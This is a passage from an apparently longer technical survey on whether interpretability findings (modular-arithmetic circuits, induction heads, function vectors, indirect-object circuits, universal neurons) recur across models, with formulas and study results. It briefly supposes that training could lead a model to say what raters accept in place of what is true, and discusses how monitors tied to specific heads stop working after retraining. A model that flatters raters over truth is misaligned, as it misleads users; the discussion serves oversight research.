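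McCracken and colleagues' result can also be read as a coarser description of the same facts. The definition of an approximate coset sets almost no limit on its size, so one can stretch all the way round the circle. They acknowledge that any neuron with a regular wave satisfies their theorem about cosets, and they attribute the proof's simplicity to "a very powerful definition". Most of the content is therefore the finding that neurons have regular waves, which Nanda and colleagues had already reported. All successful networks also agree in a trivial sense, since they all compute $(a+b) \bmod n$, and McCracken and colleagues come close to placing their result at that level. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation, and they assign the shared solution to the level of the problem, although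 elsewhere they call it an algorithm.

Both readings seem right about part of the work. The disc finding corrects a factual claim about a particular network, which a change of vocabulary could not do. The claim that every architecture runs one algorithm depends much more on what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues could accept every measurement in the later papers and still say that there are two circuits, because the logits of the two networks respond differently to their inputs. Whether modular addition is a case of universality therefore depends on the level of description. Different networks do not share the same neurons and mostly do not share the same frequencies, but they do share waves and approximate cosets. Researchers still disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two.

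Sometimes two mechanisms look different only because of the tool used to measure them. Networks also learn modular multiplication, and because a Fourier transform showed all frequencies, earlier researchers concluded that the networks must use a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so each nonzero number can be replaced with its position in that list, counting from zero. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their positions, 2 and 3, to get 5. The number at position 5 is 5, which is the remainder when $2 \times 6 = 12$ is divided by 7. With a transform suited to this ordering, the network's embedding showed only a few frequencies, as in modular addition, and its neurons fell into clean groups. The network was adding on a circle, with the numbers in a different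 order. This unification, unlike the one using approximate cosets, did not require a looser definition. But a developer whose recipe used the ordinary transform would have concluded that the mechanism was missing.

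## Induction heads: a circuit that recurs across sizes and architectures

Modular addition is an artificial task, but language models train on ordinary text, which often repeats earlier material such as surnames, stock phrases or variable names in code. The induction circuit predicts these repetitions. Researchers have found it in transformers ranging from two layers to dozens, which makes it one of the best candidates for a universal circuit in language models.

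### How two heads copy

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "red 7 blue 4 red". It can predict 7 because 7 followed "red" earlier in the text, even though nothing about English favours 7.

An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each position up to it. It attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest product with the query, and it adds information from those positions to the current one. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers. The earlier one, the previous-token head, always attends one position back and records which token it finds there:

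| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | 7 | after "red" |
| 3 | blue | after "7" |
| 4 | 4 | after "blue" |
| 5 | red | after "4" |

The later head, the induction head, forms its query at position 5 from the token "red" and its keys from these records. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the logit of 7.

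The procedure works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. It normally takes at least two layers, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

### The evidence from small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters (trained numbers). They could not read the circuit off the weights of the larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour when a sequence of random tokens appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of whatever it attends to (copying). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write the prefix-matching condition as a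 score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sequence before it repeats, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the fraction of its attention that the head gives to position $j$ from position $i$. A perfect induction head scores 1.

More than one mechanism can pass this test. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another version in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In that version, the earlier head finds the previous "red" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both versions predict 7. Whether they count as one circuit depends on the level of description, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

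Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text without any change to the weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gain jumped early in training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the usual unit of loss. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same part of training as the jump. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

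They then altered the architecture so that each key mixed in the key from one position back:

$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $s$ to a value between 0 and 1. The change does the previous-token head's job without a second layer. With it, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it sooner than they did without it.

Ablation gave the best evidence, but only for small models. In transformers of up to six layers without feed-forward networks, almost all of the gain came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward networks, the heads still contributed, but Olsson and colleagues considered the results only suggestive evidence that the heads produced most of the gain. They rated their evidence for this claim as "Strong, Causal" in the smallest models and "Medium, Correlational" in the large ones. They did not run ablations on their full-scale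 models.

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues' evidence was timing, based on about 15 snapshots of each training run, and the behavior of some individual heads. When a 40-layer model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next. The same head passed the random-token test. But they warned that other combinations of heads might form at the same moment and contribute to in-context learning.

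Later measurements confirm that the heads exist. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head. In the same experiments, removing the top head damaged copying, but removing the feed-forward network in its layer did about as much damage or more (in Pythia-70m, 2.16 for the network against 1.41 for the head). A feed-forward network has many functions, so this damage doesn't make it part of the circuit. A large drop after an ablation is therefore poor evidence that the removed component does most of the copying.

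### The same circuit without attention heads

A developer who wants a model to quote from the document it was given, not from memory, might write the target as "whenever the model quotes, an induction head must attend to the quoted passage". This target cannot apply to Mamba, which has no attention heads. Each Mamba layer keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token. Before each update, a short convolution blends the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it.

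Wang and colleagues compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160m, a transformer of similar size that uses the same tokens and trained on the same dataset. They began with features. They fitted a sparse autoencoder after every layer of both models, ran the models on a million tokens of text and recorded how strongly each latent fired on each token. They then paired each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent, from any layer, whose firing correlated best with its own:

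$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

This method compares when features fire, so the two models don't need to share coordinates. The best correlation averaged 0.74 between the two models, 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders fitted to the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by about 0.02 more than changing the seed did, and most of the shortfall from 1 appeared even when the model stayed the same. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth.

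The average is less informative about the features that matter for alignment. The best matches were mostly simple features that fire on a single word, digit or punctuation mark, which two models that share their tokens and training text would almost certainly both learn. More complex features, which would presumably include a feature for truth, usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8.

Wang and colleagues then traced Mamba's induction circuit with path patching, which lets a change spread only along chosen routes. They used sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again. Replacing the state in layer 17 (of 24) just before A reappeared lowered the logit of B more than the same change in any other layer. Further patching showed that the crucial information enters this state at the token after B, where the convolution blends A and B. When A reappears, the model uses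 A to look up the stored pair.

Like the transformer, Mamba combines each token with the one before it, then uses the current token to find the right pair. But Mamba stores the pair one token late. In "red 7 blue 4 red", the transformer stores "red 7" at position 2, whereas Mamba adds it to its state at position 3. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. Mamba could in principle store the pair without the delay, and they don't know why it doesn't. They describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative, with no measure of how similar the two are.

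The developer's target would still apply to a Mamba model only if she defined it by the mechanism's causal role. She could require that altering the model's stored link between a word and its successor changes the quotation. A recipe based on prefix-matching scores would fail because a Mamba layer has no attention heads to score, even though the mechanism is there.

### A mechanism can stay while its share shrinks

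Olsson and colleagues' larger claim, about how much of a model's in-context learning depends on induction heads, has held up less well than their claim that models have these heads.

The main rival explanation is the function vector. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot: cold, fast: slow", a small set of attention heads produces a vector that represents the task of naming opposites. In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding that vector to the residual stream for the bare prompt "good:" makes the model answer "bad". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several of the GPT-J heads that contribute to these vectors do not behave as induction heads on random tokens.

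Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how far this restored the correct answer. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on this measure did not overlap with the top 2% on induction. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%.

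They then ablated up to 20% of each model's heads and tested it on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores and vice versa, so when they removed one type they spared the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it a great deal. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects. Induction scores were much the same at every size, so the larger models still had induction heads, but their accuracy on these tasks depended far less on those heads.

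Induction heads still mattered on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. Removing them usually reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference also shrank as models got larger. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers arose because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean both this gain and learning a task from examples.

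Yin and Steinhardt's method somewhat favours function-vector heads. They chose those heads for their effect on tasks with examples and chose induction heads for how they attend to random tokens, so function-vector heads are likely to matter more on other tasks with examples. This bias does not easily explain why the gap between the two types of head grew with model size. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads when the removal included induction heads that overlapped with function-vector heads.

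The results also undermine any target that refers to a head by its location. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so the function at a fixed location changed even though continued training usually preserves a network's coordinates.

How a model gets its layers can also change how much it depends on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. One was a standard transformer, the second grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples and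 induction heads mattered more for the gain over a long text, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one. Prefix-matching scores did not predict this difference for the looped model, whose top scores ended up close to the standard model's.

The share can vary with the input even within one model. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined a model that handles both speech and text. Of its top 50 induction heads for speech, 25 were not among its top 50 for text. On a speech task, removing those 25 did about as much damage as removing all 50, while removing the heads specific to text did less damage.

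Function vectors may not be universal either. Yin and Steinhardt measured very low function-vector scores in Llama 2, and *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports a failure to get function vectors working in Google's Gemma 3. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another group of heads, which handle addition prompts where every example answer is one too high. These heads appear in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and in Llama 2 they are separate from the function-vector heads.

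The truth target could fail in the same way. A probe might find the truth signal as clearly in a larger model as in a smaller one, even if another mechanism determines more of what the larger model asserts.

### Why this circuit recurs

Aoyama and colleagues tested what text must be like for induction heads to form. They trained 60 small two-layer transformers on artificial text and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions at which an earlier token returns, and reliability is how often the same token then follows it again. Strong induction heads formed only when the two were high enough, with a boundary at roughly

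$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If earlier tokens return at half of all positions, the same token has to follow them as before about 20% of the time for induction heads to form. If they return at only 1% of positions, it has to follow about 89% of the time. Even with natural text, no induction heads formed when the models were trained on pieces of 16 tokens or fewer.

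Aoyama and colleagues could use the training set-up alone to predict when induction heads would form in models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The heads form after about $e^{13.26}/(B^{0.37}C^{0.62})$ weight updates, where $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference to the timing.

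This circuit recurs partly because it so often helps predict ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues could see its formation as a bump in the loss averaged over all tokens, whereas most abilities are too specialised to visibly affect that average. It also recurs because it needs only two heads and small models have few alternatives. Aoyama and colleagues cite a proof that a single layer could perform the same task only if it were exponentially wider.

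Kapl and colleagues found that different model designs behaved more alike when the task could be solved in only one way. They trained models to label images of handwritten characters, with eight labelled examples before each question. When they reassigned the labels in every sequence, a model could succeed only by using the examples, and every design they tried reached almost 100% accuracy. When the labels stayed fixed, a model could memorise them instead, and the grown and looped models kept more of their ability to use the examples than a standard model of the same depth.

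Honesty looks more like the task with fixed labels, but this is an argument by analogy, since none of these studies tested honesty. Predicting text about the world probably rewards a model for tracking what is true, so some signal of truth may recur for similar reasons to induction heads. But truthfulness and saying what raters accept often earn the same reward, so training need not lead different models to the same one of the two. The case for expecting models to share goals is weaker still, because developers instil goals mostly in post-training, from far less data than the base model saw, and many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

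## Task circuits: the same job across checkpoints, model families and prompts

An induction circuit is small and models use it for many purposes, but researchers have also traced larger circuits that do a single job. The best-known one completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

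A model could get the example right by picking whichever name came first, but that shortcut fails when the sentence begins "John and Mary". A developer might therefore set a mechanism-based target that requires the model to find the recipient by ruling out the giver.

### How the circuit finds Mary

Kevin Wang and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, repeated the analysis in the Pythia models. In Pythia-160m, the circuit works in three steps:

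1. Induction heads register that John has already appeared. In some other models, duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated tokens, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass on which name was repeated and where it was. This steers the next group of heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy her name to the end of the sentence. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of names that the model already expects and that appeared earlier, especially the one repeated most.

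The same type of head can have opposite effects on one task in two models. Copy-suppression heads made GPT-2 worse at this task because they lowered the logit of the correct name, but they help Pythia because they mostly lower the logit of John.

### Faithfulness, necessity and overlap

Patching every component of a large model separately takes too long, so most of the studies below estimate the effects. As in patching, they use a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, for example one in which Mary gives the drink. The basic estimate for a component $c$ is

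$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

The first factor is how much the component's activation changes between the prompts. The second is how sensitive the model's score $L$ for the right answer is to that activation. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring components, or connections between components, and call them the circuit.

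A circuit is faithful if it can do the task alone. To test this, researchers run the clean prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the score as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. If the whole model scores 3, the corrupted model −3 and the circuit 1.8, the faithfulness is $4.8/6 = 0.8$. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

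Necessity concerns the opposite experiment, in which researchers remove the circuit and keep the rest. Removing any part of a model does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the result with the removal of an equally large random set:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

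If an intact model gets every answer right, and its accuracy is 80% after the random removal and 20% after the circuit is removed, the circuit's necessity is 60%.

Overlap compares two circuits by their parts. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten heads each, with five in common, have an overlap of $5/15$, or 0.33. Unlike the other two measures, overlap involves no experiment on the model, so we cannot use it to determine whether the parts that differ matter.

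### Three hundred billion tokens of Pythia

Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits from Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. The smallest model never learned indirect object identification (IOI). In the others, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

The heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over. A similar change happened among successor heads, which, for example, raise the logit of "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head lost this function late in training, just as a head six layers further up gained more of it.

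To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues examined each of its three steps separately. At each snapshot they identified the heads of each type again by their behaviour. They then ablated the heads responsible for a step and scored the step by dividing the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced it. Name movers and copy-suppression heads carry out the last step, and its score stayed above 70%. The other two steps generally scored above 50%, with no dramatic shift when individual heads changed roles. The larger models also scored highly, although some of them used duplicate-token heads and Pythia-160m did not.

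This is good evidence that the same outline persisted. But when a score is just above 50%, other components account for almost half of a step's effect, so the outline may not be the whole algorithm. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may give different results.

They also did not vary the seed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) varied it in Pythia-14M and found that previous-token heads appeared at similar points in training under every seed. These heads are only one component of such circuits, and Pythia-14M is a very small model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether a circuit recurs in separately trained copies of the same architecture.

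### A drop after annealing

Li and Subramani's results for OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion parameters, look less stable. They took eight snapshots from the main stage of training, which covered about 4 trillion tokens, and two from after annealing. Annealing is a short final stage, here about 51 billion tokens of selected text, during which the learning rate falls.

They extracted the IOI circuit again at every snapshot, keeping the components that ranked in the top 30% in at least 95% of examples. The circuit's necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, and between 9% and 13% after annealing.

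Annealing may not have replaced the mechanism, because measured necessity could have dropped for at least two other reasons. First, the ablated set may have shrunk. When Li and Subramani used only the top 10% of components, the part of each example's circuit that nearly all examples shared fell from 19–26% late in the main stage to 7% after annealing. If the same happened with the top 30%, they removed fewer components, which should do less damage. Second, necessity is measured relative to random removal, so it would fall if annealing made the model more sensitive to random damage, even if the circuit mattered as much as before. OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components at this level, and Li and Subramani caution that removing even a handful at random lowers its accuracy a lot.

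Unlike Tigges and colleagues, they did not test the three steps of the IOI algorithm. The drop is a reason to repeat causal tests after annealing, but it doesn't show that the model uses a new method to predict "Mary".

### Comparing numbers in different model families

Circuits differ much more between model families than between checkpoints. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family had very similar circuits at different sizes. In each, a few attention heads wrote a signal that the model needed for the answer. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and many components contributed to the answer. The study concludes that similar behaviour does not imply a universal mechanism.

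This fits the Pythia results, since both studies found similar circuits within a family. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data and design, any of which might explain the similarity. For numbers, the tokenizer is an obvious candidate. Rai, Geva and Yao note that Llama 3.1 has single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers, whereas Qwen2.5 does not. A model that receives 47 as one token could have information about the number's size in the first layer, while a model that receives a 4 and a 7 must first combine them. Both models might then compare sizes in the same way, even though the information appears at different depths.

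The result is still a problem for anyone who hoped to apply findings from one model to another company's model. Whether it is evidence that the models use different algorithms depends on how much a circuit varies when the model stays the same.

### New phrasings in the same model

How well a circuit transfers between different wordings of the same task varies a good deal. Rai, Geva and Yao tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, rewriting each task in several ways. For indirect object identification (IOI), they swapped the order of the names, used the passive voice, added a third person or a filler sentence, and replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested whether it was also faithful on another variant of the same task. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit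 by more than random variation in the test examples could explain.

| Task | Pairs | Both circuits transferred | One transferred | Neither transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But each pair involves two transfers, and 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. For IOI, 20 of 42 succeeded. The criterion counts a small but measurable shortfall as a failure, just as it does a complete collapse.

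Some failures were large. In one task, the prompt listed eight objects and the box each was in, and asked what one of the boxes contained. Qwen2.5's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Two circuits may share a mechanism even when transfer works in only one direction. In Llama-3.1, a circuit extracted mainly from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work for sums of three. Adding three numbers probably requires everything that adding two does, plus something more. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are stronger evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them are IOI pairs.

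Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with high faithfulness is not necessarily a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither worked on the other task. They then extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, matching or beating each separate circuit on its own task. About 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

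### Different circuits that do the same thing

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and the prompt format fixed and changed only the words. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three separate samples of words per condition and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75 circuits.

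The models seemed to use the same mechanism for rare and common words, though comparing only the parts of the circuits could suggest a special mechanism for rare words. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared in only one frequency band's circuit also helped with words from other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also exchanged internal activations between inputs from different bands and found that the activations were interchangeable.

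Even two samples from the same band gave different circuits. This can happen because their discovery method, ACDC, tests removing each connection in turn and discards any whose removal barely changes the output. Suppose two connections carry the same information. Removing either one is harmless as long as the other remains, so the method discards the first one it tests and keeps the second. A slight change in the data can reverse which one it keeps, even though the model is the same.

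Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization. Their test could have missed very small differences between bands, and they did not examine individual token positions or features inside a component. They repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task, matching verbs to their subjects, and found the same pattern.

This need not contradict the study of phrasings, which changed the words but kept the structure of the task. Moving the question from the first box to the eighth may require a different computation. The two studies agree on the kind of task they share, copying from a repeated sequence, where all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

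In both studies, overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Even at 0.45, two circuits of equal size share about 62% of their connections.

### Heads, neurons or features

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part of a circuit. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) with circuits made of individual neurons. The same whole components recurred across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the circuits for IOI and for evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)" were identical. About 95% of the parts in these circuits were feed-forward blocks, so the circuits contain almost none of the groups of heads described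 above. In most models, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit.

Removing neuron circuits, by contrast, hurt their own task much more than others, but few neurons recurred across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that latents from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons. For IOI, 256 latents recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when they removed the top 10% of latents chosen separately for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the recipient differ from example to example.

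A list of latents would therefore make a poor IOI target even if nobody retrained the model. The list for a sentence about Mary might not work for one about Susan. The three-step description avoids this problem because it specifies what the heads do with a name, not how the model represents each name.

### Separating the model from the method

If a circuit doesn't carry over between two phrasings of a prompt in one model, it is hard to tell why it doesn't carry over between two models. The models may use different mechanisms, or they may use the same one and the researchers would have found a different circuit even if they had searched the first model again. A few controls can distinguish these explanations.

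The simplest check is to repeat the search in an unchanged model, with fresh examples and with a second discovery method. This measures how much circuits differ when the mechanism is the same, and only a larger difference between models counts as evidence about the models. The choice of discovery method can make a considerable difference. In the Llama-3.2-3B models, two attribution methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.45. Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG, which the Pythia, OLMo and phrasing studies all used, recovered just 2–15% of accuracy in their larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG did much better in the other studies, which used different tasks and measures, so this result does not show that the method is generally poor.

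Researchers should also use the same set of phrasings in every model and test how well circuits transfer between phrasings within each. If two Qwen circuits for differently worded number comparisons differ as much as a Qwen circuit and a Llama circuit, the second difference is weak evidence that the model families differ. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting examples by their attribution scores before extracting any circuits, so that one circuit does not average over several mechanisms. In all seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other variant, this sorting mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, circuits extracted from the sorted groups were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

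Tests of whether a circuit transfers must be strict enough. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit can seem to transfer. When a test removes a circuit, the equivalent safeguard is to also remove random sets of the same size and other tasks' circuits for comparison.

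Finally, a finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the method can detect a difference when one exists. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The discovery method found different circuits for the two rules, and the transfer tests showed that the circuits did different things.

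Researchers can run a circuit found with one phrasing on another because both phrasings use the same model's heads. They can't do this directly between models, because head 6 of layer 4 in one model has no particular counterpart in another. To exchange activations, they first need a way to translate between the models. Otherwise they have to compare roles, as Tigges and colleagues did, by identifying each type of head again in each model and testing whether it affects the next step in the same way.

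### What the two kinds of target would have kept

The developer who wants her model to rule out the giver can write this as a condition on particular heads or as a condition on the algorithm. The studies suggest different prospects for the two versions. (In the number-comparison study, the corresponding algorithm is one that compares the sizes of the two numbers.)

| Study | What changed | Target naming the heads or connections | Target naming the algorithm |
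|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | More training | Lost when heads swapped roles | Kept at the snapshots tested |
| Tigges and colleagues | Model size | Not applicable without finding new heads | Kept, if either kind of head may detect the repeated name |
| Li and Subramani | Annealing | In doubt, since even a newly extracted circuit mattered less | Not tested |
| *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* | Size, within the Qwen family | Kept only if researchers find the matching heads again | Probably kept |
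| *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* | Model family | Lost | Unresolved |
| Rai and colleagues | Phrasing, same model | For IOI, kept in 20 of 42 transfers | In doubt for the four pairs where neither circuit transferred |
| Makou and colleagues | Words, same model | Exact list lost, shared core kept | Kept |

In Pythia-160m, a monitor on head 6 of layer 4 would have worked between 4 and 30 billion tokens and been useless for the remaining 90% of training. The algorithm target lasted because Tigges and colleagues had a behavioural test for each type of head and could find the new heads. Without those tests, a developer would have had an accurate description of the mechanism but no way to check it.

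The algorithm target can also be too narrow. If a model identifies the recipient differently when the sentence is passive, it would fail a target that requires the three steps, even though it was working properly. A target that requires only that the model base its answer on who gave the drink would allow both methods and still exclude the shortcut of picking the first name.

The phrasing results are more worrying than the retraining results for the target that a model's assertions must agree with its own signal of truth. Researchers would probably look for the mechanism using short statements, but the assertions that matter most come in long answers, which the model may produce through a different mechanism. Before anyone retrains the model, a developer can test part of this by rewording statements she can check and seeing whether the same mechanism still determines what the model asserts.

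## Neurons and dictionary features: how many recur across training runs

Researchers had a test for each part of the circuits in the last two sections, so they could recognise those circuits in a new model. They have no such test for most of what a model represents, probably including any signal of truth. To find these representations again, they have to compare neurons across networks, or compare features extracted from many neurons at once. Published estimates of how much recurs range from about 1% to over 90%, and a lot of that spread comes from differences in method rather than differences between the networks.

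### Pairing neurons by what they fire on

*Convergent Learning* compared four copies of an image classifier, trained from different seeds, with accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. It ran the same images through two copies and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons in the same layer. Two neurons that rise and fall together have a correlation close to 1, even if they have different indices and fire at different strengths.

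Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none with a correlation above 0.5. The share without one was 17% in the first layer, rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three, and fell to 75% in the fifth.

Groups of neurons sometimes matched where single neurons did not. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five neurons from one network usually predicted a neuron in the other fairly well. To explain the mismatches, the researchers suggested that one network might use six neurons to cover human faces while another uses five. Matching neurons one to one would then pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron, even though both networks cover the same faces. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them. But from the third layer on, the weighted sums predicted poorly, and the researchers did not know why.

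In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave curve detectors as an example of universality. These are neurons that fire on a curved edge at a particular orientation. Such simple features are among the most likely to recur, so they were a poor guide to whether the rest of a network would recur too.

Language models came later. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT2-medium on 100 million tokens of text. Each neuron had tens of thousands of possible partners, so its best correlation could be fairly high by luck. They therefore subtracted a baseline:

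$$\varrho_i = \operatorname*{mean}_m \Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of another copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and a random mixture of that copy's neurons. If the copies shared only the overall space, and neurons were arbitrary axes within it, random mixtures would match neuron $i$ as well as real neurons do, and the score would be about zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5.

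Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m and 4.2% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but left the matter open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the difference between the two GPT-2 sizes could come from how universality is measured. If the best random mixture improves with model size faster than the best real neuron does, subtracting the mixture's score from the neuron's can by itself lower the share.

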